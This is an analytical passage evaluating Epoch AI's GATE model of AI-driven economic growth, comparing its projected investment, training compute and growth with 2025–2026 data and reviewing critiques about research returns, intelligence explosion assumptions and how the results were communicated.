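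Potlogea and Ho assumed that investors saw equal odds of AI stopping at 30% of tasks or going on to automate all of them. Together with the research wedge, this uncertainty cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. The wedge had very little effect on its own, so the uncertainty accounts for most of the fall.

Even pessimistic investors have good reason to spend heavily in this test, because in the bad case AI still goes from automating 10% of tasks to 30%. That step alone can raise output by half in the default economy. Investors are certain that this first increase will come and how much computing power it will take, and are unsure only about what follows. A harsher test would include a chance that AI stays near 10%, or that the increase begins much later. The add-on cannot represent a later start, because all its curves must begin rising at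 the same point.

Uncertainty also disappears just when growth takes off. Once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, the planner becomes certain that full automation is possible and has the same foresight as in the default run. Epoch AI assumes that the most optimistic curve is always the true one, so every surprise for investors is good news. Real investors also have to consider that AI might fall short of their expectations after they have built the data centres.

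### What might explain the gap

Investment of 15% of output is still about 80 times Epoch's figure for actual spending in 2024, which was 200 billion dollars. Spending has risen since, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP, but that increase closes little of the gap to the simulated level.

Potlogea and Ho list further explanations. Investors may expect regulation to slow the adoption of AI or governments to tax away unusually high profits. Investors may also be unsure what it will cost to automate physical work. They may dislike risks whose odds they cannot estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow what other investors do. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. The developers say it is "hard to pin down the main culprit".

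They nevertheless treat the simulations as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They add that if the 25 trillion dollar figure is even close to right, current spending is too cautious and talk of a bubble is mistaken. Whether this follows depends on why investors spend less than the model's planner, which they could not determine. If companies hold back because others would reap the benefits, or because investors are copying each other, the world may well be investing too little. But investors who expect years of regulatory delay, or who know that nobody has built the robots, have sound reasons to spend less than the planner, and in that case the 25 trillion dollar figure is too high.

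## The model's first two years against the actual economy

GATE's simulation starts at the beginning of 2025 and projects 20 to 25 trillion dollars of investment in AI in the first year. Actual investment over nearly two years has been a small fraction of that.

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, add up the capital spending of five companies in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion in 2025 and are forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They leave out companies outside the United States and several smaller data-centre owners, which spent another $38 billion or so in 2025.

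World growth has stayed ordinary. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Hou's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*. The 2026 forecast is little changed from the 3.0% in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026).

Training runs are harder to compare because GATE measures them in effective compute. In its documentation, Epoch AI assumes that training compute grows by five orders of magnitude a decade and that algorithms improve by 70% a year. Together, these increase the largest run's effective compute about fivefold each year. The last row of the table extends that trend to mid-2027 and compares the result with the run required in GATE for an automated share of 30%.

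| | GATE's default run | Actual, forecast or trend |
|---|---|---|
| World growth, 2025 | – | 3.5% |
| World growth, 2026 | – | 3.1% |
| World growth, 2027 | 23% | 3.4% |
| AI investment, 2025 | $20–25 trillion | $0.38 trillion |
| AI investment, 2026 | – | $0.76 trillion |
| Largest training run, mid-2027 (effective FLOP) | about 2×10^29 | about 3×10^27 |

The growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are a weak test of GATE, because growth in its default run doesn't surge until 2027. Before automation begins, GATE's economy should grow more slowly than the real one. If investment only replaces worn-out buildings and machines, the growing workforce raises output by about 0.2% a year.

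AI has already added to measured growth, but mostly through construction and equipment. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of America's 2.2% growth in the year to the end of 2025. Hou reports that the IMF also treats AI investment as a boost to demand for now and leaves open whether higher productivity will follow. GATE has no such demand effect, so every dollar the planner spends on chips reduces spending on something else.

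### The odds on 2027

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin gave their odds of about one in a thousand before they discussed the paper. Benzell joked that the easiest way to get such growth in 2027 would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026, and Fradkin agreed that growth is often very fast after a war. World output would have had to fall by about 13% in 2026 for a 23% rebound to return it only to the level the IMF now expects for 2027. Output grew in 2026 instead, so growth of 23% in 2027 could not be a rebound of this kind.

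Potlogea and Ho put no number on "extremely unlikely". *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes Ege Erdil, who started the project, as also not expecting American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He thought such growth would take longer to arrive than it does in the model.

Cunningham lists GATE alongside thirteen other estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve of the thirteen lie between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, and the other, from a scenario with full automation within twenty years, is 18 points. Two years of growth slightly above 3% cannot show which of the twelve is closest. They don't make 23% growth more likely, and the investment and training figures make it look less likely than it did in May 2025.

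### What the investment shortfall changes

GATE's investment figure for 2025 is between 50 and 70 times what the five companies spent. The error comes from the jump the model predicts after 2024, because its starting figure was close. Epoch assumed spending of $200 billion in 2024, and the five companies spent $226 billion. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model's early investment can be quite different from today's. Actual spending more than tripled between 2024 and 2026, which is unusually fast for an industry of this size. If it doubled every year from now on, it would reach GATE's figure for 2025 in about 2031.

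By GATE's own equations, even a shortfall this large has little effect on what AI can do. The table below gives the automated share at the end of each year for three cases. The first uses the five companies' spending, including Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. The second assumes spending of $25 trillion a year, all of it on chips. These two cases assume that every available chip is used for training, as GATE's planner can choose to do, and that chips and algorithms improve at Epoch's starting rates. The third case has no planner and extends the trend in the largest training run.

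| End of year | Actual and forecast spending, all chips in one run | $25 trillion a year, all chips in one run | Trend in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2026 | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| 2027 | 29% | 38% | 10% |

With actual spending, automation in GATE runs less than a year behind the $25 trillion path. GATE's adjustment cost for chips is so steep that $25 trillion buys only 3.4 times as many chips in 2025 as $381 billion does.

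The delay is much longer in the last column, which assumes that nobody pools the world's chips. If the trend holds, the largest run reaches GATE's ramp early in 2028 and an automated share of 30% around the start of 2030, about three years later than in GATE. The surge therefore comes as early as 2027 more because GATE assumes one planner controls every chip than because of the trillions of dollars invested.

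Low investment matters more for putting AI to work, because newly automated tasks need so many chips. For a task harder than 30% of the world's work, supplying as many digital workers as 1% of the human workforce would take nearly 60 million H100s at first, before algorithms improve. At Epoch's price of $40,000 each, those chips would cost about $2.3 trillion, twice what the five companies will have spent in 2025 and 2026 together. Lower spending would therefore flatten the surge as well as delay it, because there would be too few chips for AI to do many of the jobs it was capable of.

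A miss in 2027 would not by itself refute GATE's automation curve, since a defender could reply that the surge is late because the real economy has no planner. A better test will come when the effective compute of the largest training run has grown about 5,000-fold since the start of 2025. If AI still does little more of the world's work by then, the curve is wrong. If AI can do far more of it but economic growth stays near 3%, the error is in how the model gets from AI's abilities to economic output.

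In the technical paper, Epoch AI suggests that users try matching the model to current spending on computing, and its impact report for 2025 still lists calibration with real data as further work. Users can cut investment in at least one way, by raising η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value, from 1.45 to 6. When consumption grows by 20% a year, the planner would then demand an annual return of 125% instead of 34%. But this would match the data for a doubtful reason, because it would attribute low spending to people hardly caring about becoming richer, when the real obstacles may be different.

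### Working backwards from company spending

GATE starts with assumptions about AI and calculates how much the world should invest. Wachter and Wachter instead take investment as given, assume that the companies expect at least to break even, and ask how much more productive AI must become for the spending to make sense.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Occasionally a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector, and companies respond by expanding their equipment in the same proportion. The rest of the economy is unaffected, and wages and financing adjust without friction. AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. In 2022, before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion. If that spending only replaced worn-out equipment, they owned about $620 billion of it.

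Wachter and Wachter treat all spending from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion in total, as the response to one boom that has already happened. Part of the money expands the stock of equipment and the rest replaces what wears out over the four years. The size of the boom follows:

productivity multiple = (total investment / initial equipment + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ)

δ is the 25% depreciation rate. The formula gives (3.95 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.7. The return investors demand cancels out, so this step needs no assumption about it.

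A boom of that size adds about 5% to GDP, because the AI sector was only about 3% of the economy to begin with. The larger figures need further booms. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030, each as large as the first, which gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Per year, compounded over seven years |
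|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 6.8% |

These gains come on top of ordinary growth. The top scenario's gain is about 40 percentage points in the paper's introduction but 58 in its abstract and results.

Only the 5% comes from the investment data. The other two figures depend on the assumption that later booms match the first and on the assumed 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Their range of 5 to 58 points is therefore based much less on measurement than it appears to be.

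Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion in spending behind even the 5% figure consists of forecasts and estimates for 2026 and 2027, and no company had issued formal guidance for 2027. If spending in 2027 just matched the forecast for 2026, the productivity multiple would fall only from 2.7 to 2.4, and the gain in GDP from 5% to a little over 4%.

A more serious problem is that the method measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter accept that the spending could be a bubble, or that companies racing for the same customers could together build too much. To test the second possibility, they repeat the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the sole survivor. The multiple ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each company still seems to expect a large boom. The method could also err in the other direction, since cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly,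 would invest less than the technology justifies.

The same formula shows how far real investors are from GATE's planner. If the five companies had spent $25 trillion over the four years, the implied productivity multiple would be about 23, and GDP would rise by roughly 70%. Their actual plans imply a gain about one-fourteenth as large. They are betting on strong growth in their own industry, but their spending doesn't suggest they expect the world economy to grow by 23% in a year.

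### What interest rates say about expected growth

Bond prices offer another way to gauge expectations. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* lists as related reading, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would have little reason to save. Low long-term rates would suggest that investors expect neither.

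The same logic applies to GATE's planner, whose required return rises by about 25 percentage points when consumption growth goes from 3% to 20%. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.7%, so bond investors clearly don't regard GATE's default run as the likely future.

Investors could still see a fair chance of explosive growth. If they saw a 10% chance that consumption would grow by 20% a year for a decade, and otherwise expected 3%, the real yield on a ten-year bond would rise by only about one percentage point with GATE's value of η. At a 50% chance, it would rise by about six. Most of a bond's value comes from what it pays if growth stays ordinary, because people who had become enormously rich would hardly notice the payment. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against a confident forecast of explosive growth but weak evidence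 against a 10% chance of it.

Wachter and Wachter find an even smaller effect. In their model, long-run growth eventually averages about 7% a year, yet the interest rate on safe debt rises by only about half a percentage point, because people facing so much uncertainty still want safe assets. Investors demand about three points more from stocks than before to compensate for the risk. Government bond yields might rise even less, because lenders would worry less about default. Two points more annual growth than in a future without AI would cut America's debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65% over thirty years.

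Researchers cannot run this test directly on GATE because the model has no interest rates. Epoch AI recognises this limitation. Market prices reflect expectations about later years, so researchers could check a version of GATE with markets before the growth it predicts was due. Investment is the only forward-looking quantity in the current model that they can compare with data.

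## The objection that the model is too cautious about AI research

Economists mostly doubt that the world could put AI to work as fast as it does in GATE, while people who forecast AI progress tend to find the model too cautious. They expect AI systems to take over the research that produces better AI, so that each generation speeds up the next, and GATE leaves this out. Its AI can eventually do every task in the economy, yet the pace of AI research depends only on how much money the planner spends on it and how much researchers have already discovered.

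### From research spending to better chips and software

Equation 4 of the technical paper sets the pace of progress. For software it reads:

yearly growth of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency relative to the start of 2025, so it begins at 1. I is yearly spending on software research. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps, and φ sets how much harder progress becomes as discoveries accumulate. At the default φ of 0.32, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 20%, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Epoch AI chooses the constant θ so that growth starts at its estimate of today's rate. The hardware equation has the same form, but replaces S with H, the computing power that a dollar of chips provides.

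Equations 5 and 6 add a ceiling by multiplying the growth rate by this fraction:

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S(0))

The fraction is 1 at the start and falls to 0 when efficiency reaches its maximum, S_max. The default maximum for software is 10,000 times the starting level, so each tenfold gain lowers the fraction by 0.25.

| Default | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth a year | 27.5% | 70% |
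| Initial research spending a year | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| λ (effect of spending) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ (growing difficulty) | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| Maximum total gain | 100,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Epoch AI calls the software ceiling highly speculative and gives three rough arguments for its size. An estimate of the minimum computation image recognition could require leaves room for ten orders of magnitude of improvement, and a comparison with the human brain leaves room for about twelve. The third argument is that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and will more likely than not do so again. The model's default ceiling matches the lowest of these figures, four orders of magnitude.

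The next table applies the equations to software at the default values. In the last column, research spending has risen by the same factor as efficiency.

| Gain in software efficiency so far | Growth, constant spending | Growth, spending up equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 10-fold | 25% | 35% |
| 100-fold | 8% | 15% |
| 1,000-fold | 2% | 5% |

At constant spending, the first hundredfold gain takes more than twenty years. Spending more does little to prevent the slowdown. Even without the ceiling, keeping growth at 70% after a hundredfold gain would take about 37,000 times the initial spending, or $186 trillion a year, more than the world economy produced at the model's start. Hardware would do better, still improving by about 12% a year after a hundredfold gain at constant spending, and by 22% if spending had also risen a hundredfold.

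### Returns to research above and below one

The rapid slowdown in software depends on how Epoch AI converted an estimate about researchers into one about money. Epoch started from work by Erdil and colleagues (2024), whose best data came from the chess program Stockfish. They found an exponent of about 0.4 for human research labour and, across several kinds of software, including computer vision, a ratio of λ to φ of about 1.25. Epoch divided 0.4 by 1.25 to get its φ of 0.32.

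It then multiplied the 0.4 by 0.35, because research labour grows less than proportionally with research spending. That gives the default λ of 0.14 and lowers the ratio from 1.25 to about 0.44. The conversion implies that a hundredfold rise in spending buys only five times as much research labour.

A ratio of one is the threshold for self-sustaining research. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the remaining discoveries are harder. If the ratio is above one, the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty and each doubling comes sooner than the last, while below one each doubling takes longer. Without the ceiling, progress would speed up by about 6% with every doubling at a ratio of 1.25 and slow down by about 12% at 0.44.

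The case for the lower figure rests on a shortage of talented people. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell questioned whether money alone could produce more AI research, or whether progress depends on a few geniuses. Fradkin thought there was plenty of spare talent but it was hard to persuade people to change fields. Either view supports a low λ while people do the research, but not once AI does it, since a company can then add researchers by running more copies. Epoch describes a lower λ as a way to represent human bottlenecks in research and get more conservative results. But λ stays at 0.14 throughout the simulation, even after AI can do every task that people do, which presumably includes AI research.

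Restoring the ratio of 1.25 would not make progress accelerate, because the ceiling on gains slows progress from the first gain onwards. With a ceiling of 10,000-fold, the ratio has to exceed about 1.34 before progress accelerates. Users can raise the ceiling to 100 million-fold, which lowers that threshold to about 1.17. They can also raise λ to 1, far above Epoch's estimate for human researchers. But research in GATE still depends on spending, so better software can speed it up only by first making the whole economy richer.

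The evidence for any of these numbers is thin. Chess programs and image recognition may be poor guides to research on language models, where experiments are much more expensive. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, called on Epoch to estimate the returns for language models directly (*All of deep's Comments + Replies*). AI companies would supply data on their algorithmic improvements, staff numbers and computing used for experiments, and Epoch could publish only the final estimate, to avoid helping competitors build better AI. The commenter thought companies were somewhat unlikely to agree.

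### Inconsistencies in the appendix

The tables of default values in Appendix D of the technical paper are inconsistent in several places with the explanations below them.

| Quantity | Appendix table | Appendix text | Effect of the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum software gain | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold | After a 100-fold gain, growth at constant spending is 8% or 10% |
| Initial software research spending | $5 billion | $10 billion in the heading, $5 billion in the calculation | Initial growth is 70% or 77% |
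| Default λ for software | 0.0625 | 0.14 | Initial growth is 12% or 70% |
| Lowest λ for software | 0.14 | 0.25 | Both are at or above the default in the text |

The two errors in λ are probably misprints. With θ at its default, only a λ of 0.14 reproduces the 70% growth that Epoch AI says it started from. The text's minimum of 0.25 is for research labour, and converting it to money at the pessimistic rate of 0.25 gives 0.0625. So the table's minimum and default seem to be swapped.

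A less visible error affects the hardware ceiling. Epoch calculates the ceiling from its estimate of the greatest possible energy efficiency of chips for 4-bit numbers, 5×10^15 operations per joule. Its estimate for the longer 16-bit numbers is about 3×10^14. If GATE measures computing in 16-bit operations, as the conversion suggests, the maximum gain should be about 10,000-fold, a tenth of the default. The error makes the model too optimistic about chips, but the effect is modest. With the lower ceiling, hardware would improve by about 10% a year instead of 12% after a hundredfold gain.

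### Greenblatt's objections

In *Comments from Ryan*, his review for Epoch, Greenblatt listed what he considered the hardest and most important questions about how fast AI could take off. He asked how the returns to software research fall near its limits, how AI systems become better researchers as developers train them with more computing power, and whether AI could change how fast companies build chip factories. He judged GATE's assumptions on these points fatal.

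The ceiling in equation 6 addresses Greenblatt's question about limits, since it gradually slows software research. He was right on the other two points. Equation 4 does not make research more productive as AI improves. Doubling the stock of chips within a year also costs ten times the normal price at any stage of automation, even if AI systems build the factories. Greenblatt thought that very advanced AI might even bypass the existing supply chain, for example through nanotechnology.

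His complaint that GATE ignores superhuman speed and quality follows from how the model counts digital workers. A system that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten workers, which is reasonable for processing invoices. But in research, one scientist who can do ten years of thinking in a year may get much further than ten scientists working in parallel for a year, because each idea builds on earlier ones. GATE also leaves out quality, so a system that designs better algorithms than any human could is worth no more than a large enough number of average researchers.

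Greenblatt also noted that the model does not appear to set aside any computing for research experiments. He believed that companies were using more computing for research than for either training AI systems or running them. If so, research took up at least a third of the total, or about $67 billion of the $200 billion that Epoch assumes for computing investment in 2024. Epoch's figure for software research is $5 billion, which covers salaries of $100,000 for 50,000 researchers but not the computers they use.

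This omission pushes the results in both directions. Leaving out experiments gives the planner more computing for training than real companies have. It also makes a large increase in research look easier to afford, because spending $5 trillion a year would be a thousandfold increase on Epoch's figure but only about 75-fold on $67 billion. But the simulated chip boom would also give researchers far more computing for experiments, and GATE does not count this as a benefit to their work.

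Greenblatt could not work out which settings made Epoch's 95th-percentile scenario so much milder than his own median forecast, and he suspected that no available setting could make up for his disagreement with the model's structure. His suspicion seems justified, because GATE's percentile scenarios differ only in the numbers used in a fixed set of equations, and no choice of numbers adds AI systems doing AI research to the model. The 95th-percentile scenario therefore cannot represent an upper limit for someone who rejects those equations.

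Others have made the same complaint in forum discussions. One forecaster, while defending a different model of AI takeoff, sympathised with readers who rejected a model's whole framework rather than its settings, and felt somewhat the same way about GATE. Another participant thought forecasters should now focus on testing basic assumptions, such as whether AI can set off rapid improvement in its own software or greatly expand chip production. This participant thought these assumptions already determine the conclusion, so the range of each setting matters less.

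### The software intelligence explosion

Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that some AI researchers consider GATE far too conservative for this reason. They use the term software intelligence explosion for a process in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves without needing more chips or rapid economic growth. In a note to their essay, they say that GATE cannot produce such an explosion as people usually describe it. In the model, software efficiency could in principle rise by several orders of magnitude within a year, but only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, for example above 1,000% a year.

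GATE's default equations support this objection. For software to improve a hundredfold in one year, research spending would have to be about 700,000 times its initial level, or about 32 times world output, even if discoveries did not become harder to make.

A user can get rapid software progress more easily by raising θ, the scaling constant. Epoch allows values up to 1,000, and its default is about 0.03. Multiplying the default by ten makes software more than twenty times as efficient within the first year at constant spending. But that progress comes from human researchers who are extraordinarily productive from the first day, and it slows as they make discoveries. An intelligence explosion would instead begin when AI could do the research, and it would speed up at first.

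GATE's equations can produce much faster software progress if labour replaces money as the research input. Suppose AI takes over software research and immediately supplies a thousand times as much labour, equivalent to 50 million people, and the number of AI researchers then grows in proportion to software efficiency. With the exponent of 0.4 for labour and the default ceiling, software becomes about 2,000 times as efficient in one year. If the planner instead raises spending a thousandfold, to $5 trillion a year, the exponent of 0.14 for money applies, and efficiency rises only about fourfold.

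Most of the difference comes from the sudden increase in researchers, which GATE does not allow. Without that jump, progress would accelerate only gently at a ratio of 1.25, even with no ceiling. The 2,000-fold result also assumes that each of the 50 million AI researchers would be fully productive. If they shared the same chips for experiments, many would be waiting for results, and the gain would be much smaller. The calculation shows that GATE excludes an explosion by measuring research in dollars, without testing the possibility, but it does not establish that an explosion is likely.

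That choice fits the views of Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on the model. Erdil doubts that a software-only explosion is likely, and both have argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than research. Even if they are right about the value, automating research could still improve software and so bring forward the automation of ordinary work.

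### Inventions outside computing

Fradkin and Benzell doubted GATE's growth forecast for 2027, but they also found the model too pessimistic in one respect. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin pointed out that the model's world automates everything without using AI to invent anything new. His example of what the model misses was a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to switch its heating and cooling on and off, so that the building costs less to run even though no worker loses a task.

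Benzell thought this was a common failing in economic models of AI. In his view, AI is most useful for improving tasks that machines already do, and he found it hard to call GATE's projections realistic when the model left out that effect.

Epoch AI agrees that GATE's growth estimates may be too conservative because the model holds total factor productivity constant. It also accepts that this assumption rules out one of the effects economists have discussed most, that AI could speed up research in general. Epoch gives a practical reason for the assumption. If AI raised productivity everywhere and the extra output paid for more AI, growth could be hyperbolic, with the growth rate itself rising until output became infinite by a certain date. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario shows this kind of growth around 2060. GATE's planner has to compare future paths of consumption, which is difficult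 when some of them have no limit. Epoch expects that a model with such growth would also need limits on energy, raw materials and heat.

The omission makes little difference for the years just after 2025. An extra percentage point of productivity growth adds one point to output growth at first, and about one and a half once other capital has grown in proportion. Even a rise in productivity growth from 1% to 3%, which economists would regard as extraordinary, would add only two or three points to a growth forecast of 23%. Over several decades the omission could matter a great deal, because productivity could keep rising after AI had taken over every existing task.

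### After full automation

Epoch's guide to GATE explains that, in the model, the computing devoted to training falls to zero after full automation. Epoch adds that training might remain worthwhile in reality, because AI could learn to do valuable things that no person can. It warns that the model is likely to make poor predictions close to full automation and afterwards.

The model's equations imply that training should remain useful for a while longer than the guide suggests. AI first becomes able to do every task when the largest training run reaches 10^34 effective FLOP. The hardest tasks still carry the full inference penalty at that point, and more training keeps reducing it until the run reaches 10^36.5 effective FLOP, after which a larger run has no value.

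The LessWrong commenter who thought that GATE understated AI's effects over the next decade or two quoted Epoch's warning in support. The warning is mainly about the period around and after full automation, so it supports the complaint only if that period begins within those two decades. It does in the default run, where Benzell, reading the results from the interactive version, placed full automation between about 2035 and 2040.

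Growth after that point comes from accumulating chips and other capital. Epoch AI says its model gradually approaches what economists call AK growth, in which output rises in proportion to capital and investment alone can sustain steady growth. It notes that such models often predict a plateau in growth after full automation, and that adding research outside computing to the model would show whether the plateau is real.

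GATE's physical limits do little to keep its long-run figures believable. Even with the cap on heat from chips and the ceiling on software, the model allows more than ten billion times as much digital labour as the present human workforce could supply. Benzell thought the model more or less broke down at this point and its GDP growth figures became meaningless, though he acknowledged that Epoch had never presented GATE as a good long-run forecast.

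### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI is going to speed up its own development, the effect should appear first at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster whom Epoch thanks for comments on GATE. Around March 2025, he estimated in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies* that AI assistance had so far sped up AI progress by only a few per cent, too little to distinguish from zero in the data. He expected the effect to become large if trends continued, possibly large enough to make up for slower growth in computing.

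He was replying to Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, who had heard from research engineers that AI assistants made them more than three times as fast. Steinhardt later explained that he meant writing code, not algorithmic progress as a whole. After checking again with one of his contacts, he reported that the main delay was now waiting for experiments to finish. He thought more automation might not solve this, at least until AI could choose better experiments than people do.

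Kokotajlo doubted that coding was really three times as fast for the work that mattered. If it was, he guessed, overall algorithmic progress might be about 30% faster. On those figures, coding takes up roughly a third of the research process. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, progress would be only about 50% faster, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Economists expect the same kind of bottleneck in the wider economy, and forecasters who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain how AI will overcome it in research.

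A 30% speed-up would still be substantial by GATE's standards. To achieve it in the model, the planner would have to spend about six and a half times as much on software research, roughly $33 billion a year instead of $5 billion. In practice, companies could get the same gain by giving their existing staff better tools.

The rate of AI progress alone doesn't show how much of it is due to AI assistance. Epoch's index of AI capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before an acceleration in 2024, and by about 15 a year afterward. As one forum commenter pointed out, the acceleration came at least eighteen months before AI coding tools were giving researchers much help, so it is weak evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

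*My picture of the present in AI* expects that Anthropic is getting a larger engineering speed-up than OpenAI, and OpenAI a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. The speed-up has also made it more common for nobody, including the AI systems, to fully understand how a piece of code works. This does little damage to much AI research, because experiments usually take place in fairly small, separate projects that people and AI systems can understand well enough. Easier testing also catches some errors that programmers would once have missed.

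## How Epoch said the model should be used, and how it was used

In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI told users not to treat GATE's results as its forecasts, but it also announced those results as predictions. Its main statements, in order of date, were:

| Date | Where | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Technical paper | Users can calibrate their expectations about growth, investment and the timing of automation |
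| 21 March 2025 | Documentation | Results depend on the assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts |
| 21 March 2025 | Release post | Results are not precise predictions but describe dynamics that are likely to occur |
| March 2025 | Announcement on X | GATE "predicts" 30% annual growth |
| 20 June 2025 | Essay by Potlogea and Ho | The simulations are a reason to expect faster growth and to suspect underinvestment in AI |

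These statements conflict less than they seem to. Economists often use "predict" for whatever follows from a model's assumptions, and Epoch AI does the same in its documentation, where it calls GATE's results conditional forecasts. Someone can accept that certain settings lead to growth of 23% and still doubt the settings, as Potlogea and Ho do. But readers on X saw the 30% figure without any conditions.

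Elsewhere, Epoch went beyond conditional results and made claims about the real world. The technical paper suggests that the planner's choices may be "a reasonable forecast of how the future may unfold" if the most important markets are competitive. In the release post, Epoch described the results as dynamics that "we are likely to see play out in AI".

The interactive version also offered ready-made scenarios that set the parameters to their median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values. The percentile labels made the results look like a range of forecasts. A run with every parameter at its 95th percentile is much more extreme than a 95th-percentile outcome, because the parameters are unlikely to all be so favourable at once. Epoch AI considers four parameters the most important: the training requirement, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. If those four were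 independent, followed bell curves and had equal effects that added up, an outcome at least that extreme would have a probability of about 1 in 2,000, rather than 1 in 20.

### GATE as a forecast

The Future of Life Institute presented its interview with Erdil under the question "How Close Are We to AGI?" GATE cannot answer that question on its own, because the user chooses how much computing power AGI requires. The model then calculates how soon a planner who knows that requirement would meet it.

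Cunningham's table of growth forecasts, a draft dated 6 November 2025, lists GATE as "+30%". The column is for extra annual growth from AI, but 30% is a total growth rate, so the extra growth would be about 27 percentage points.

The table also mixes a conditional result with economists' estimates for a fixed period, usually about a decade. Daron Acemoglu, for example, gets his entry of 0.07 points a year by assuming that firms profitably automate 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save 27% of the labour cost on each. In GATE's default run, AI becomes able to do another 20% of tasks in about two years. At Acemoglu's pace of automation, GATE's task formula would give extra growth of at most 0.9% a year, even with plentiful AI labour and workers who move freely. Most of the gap therefore comes from the assumed pace of automation. Much of the rest comes from GATE's assumption that AI labour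 becomes almost free, whereas Acemoglu assumes a 27% saving.

Cunningham puts the caveats in notes below the table, where he quotes Erdil's doubts and mentions that Epoch designed GATE for qualitative insights. In the same notes, he cites growth above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks and growth of 12% when it can do 40%. He doesn't explain that the 12% comes from a run with all three add-ons switched on, so growth appears to fall as automation spreads.

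Not everyone at Epoch expected the surge in GATE's default run. Fradkin said on *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that many people there thought a takeoff would take closer to thirty years than two.

### Verdicts on usefulness

Before discussing the paper, Benzell gave a 90% chance that a model of this kind would be useful for scenario planning. Fradkin also expected it to be useful, but only in the sense of being interesting, and Benzell objected that this was a low bar. Afterwards, Benzell rejected GATE as a prediction tool. He adopted Fradkin's view of it as a bridge between technologists and economists, but concluded that it was "not quite a practical tool yet". He gave no new probability.

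Benzell wanted a model for policymakers that included government budgets. Faster growth would help governments pay for pensions and health care, but they might also have to support people who had lost their jobs or pay for an arms race. Rising interest rates would soon make their debts more expensive, since much government debt is short-term. GATE has no government budget and no interest rates, so a finance ministry could not use it to study these problems. Benzell was seeking funding for his own research in this area, so he had an interest in pointing out the gap.

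Golub was more favourable. In his review for Epoch AI, he recommended the paper to any economist interested in the practical macroeconomics of AI. He expected disagreement about its formulas, but thought writing them down gave people "a starting point to argue about".

Golub also wanted the paper to begin with a much simpler model that showed one important insight, as Charles Jones's papers often do. Epoch's published paper instead describes all three modules in words at that point. The task formula suggests what a simpler model could look like. If AI labour is plentiful, workers move freely and other capital stays fixed, the default settings give:

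growth of output ≈ 1.65 × yearly rate at which AI takes over the remaining human tasks

In the default run, AI takes over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year between 2025 and 2027, which gives growth of roughly 20%, or 23% with compounding. At the tightest bottleneck that Epoch allows, the multiplier falls from 1.65 to 0.78. Golub could explain this to a colleague in a short conversation, and the colleague would see that the result depends heavily on how fast AI takes over tasks.

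Greenblatt thought AI forecasters would want concrete results and takeaways, with example forecasts in the introduction. He considered Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff report much better suited to that audience. The published GATE paper has illustrative graphs but no results section, so most readers learned about the results from the release post and the announcement on X.

### Changing beliefs with an unreliable model

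Potlogea and Ho reject the default run's figure for 2027 but treat the simulations as a reason to change one's beliefs about growth and investment. This is reasonable if the model is wrong about amounts but right about general patterns. A simple epidemic model, for example, can show that an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person, even if its predicted date for the peak is far off.

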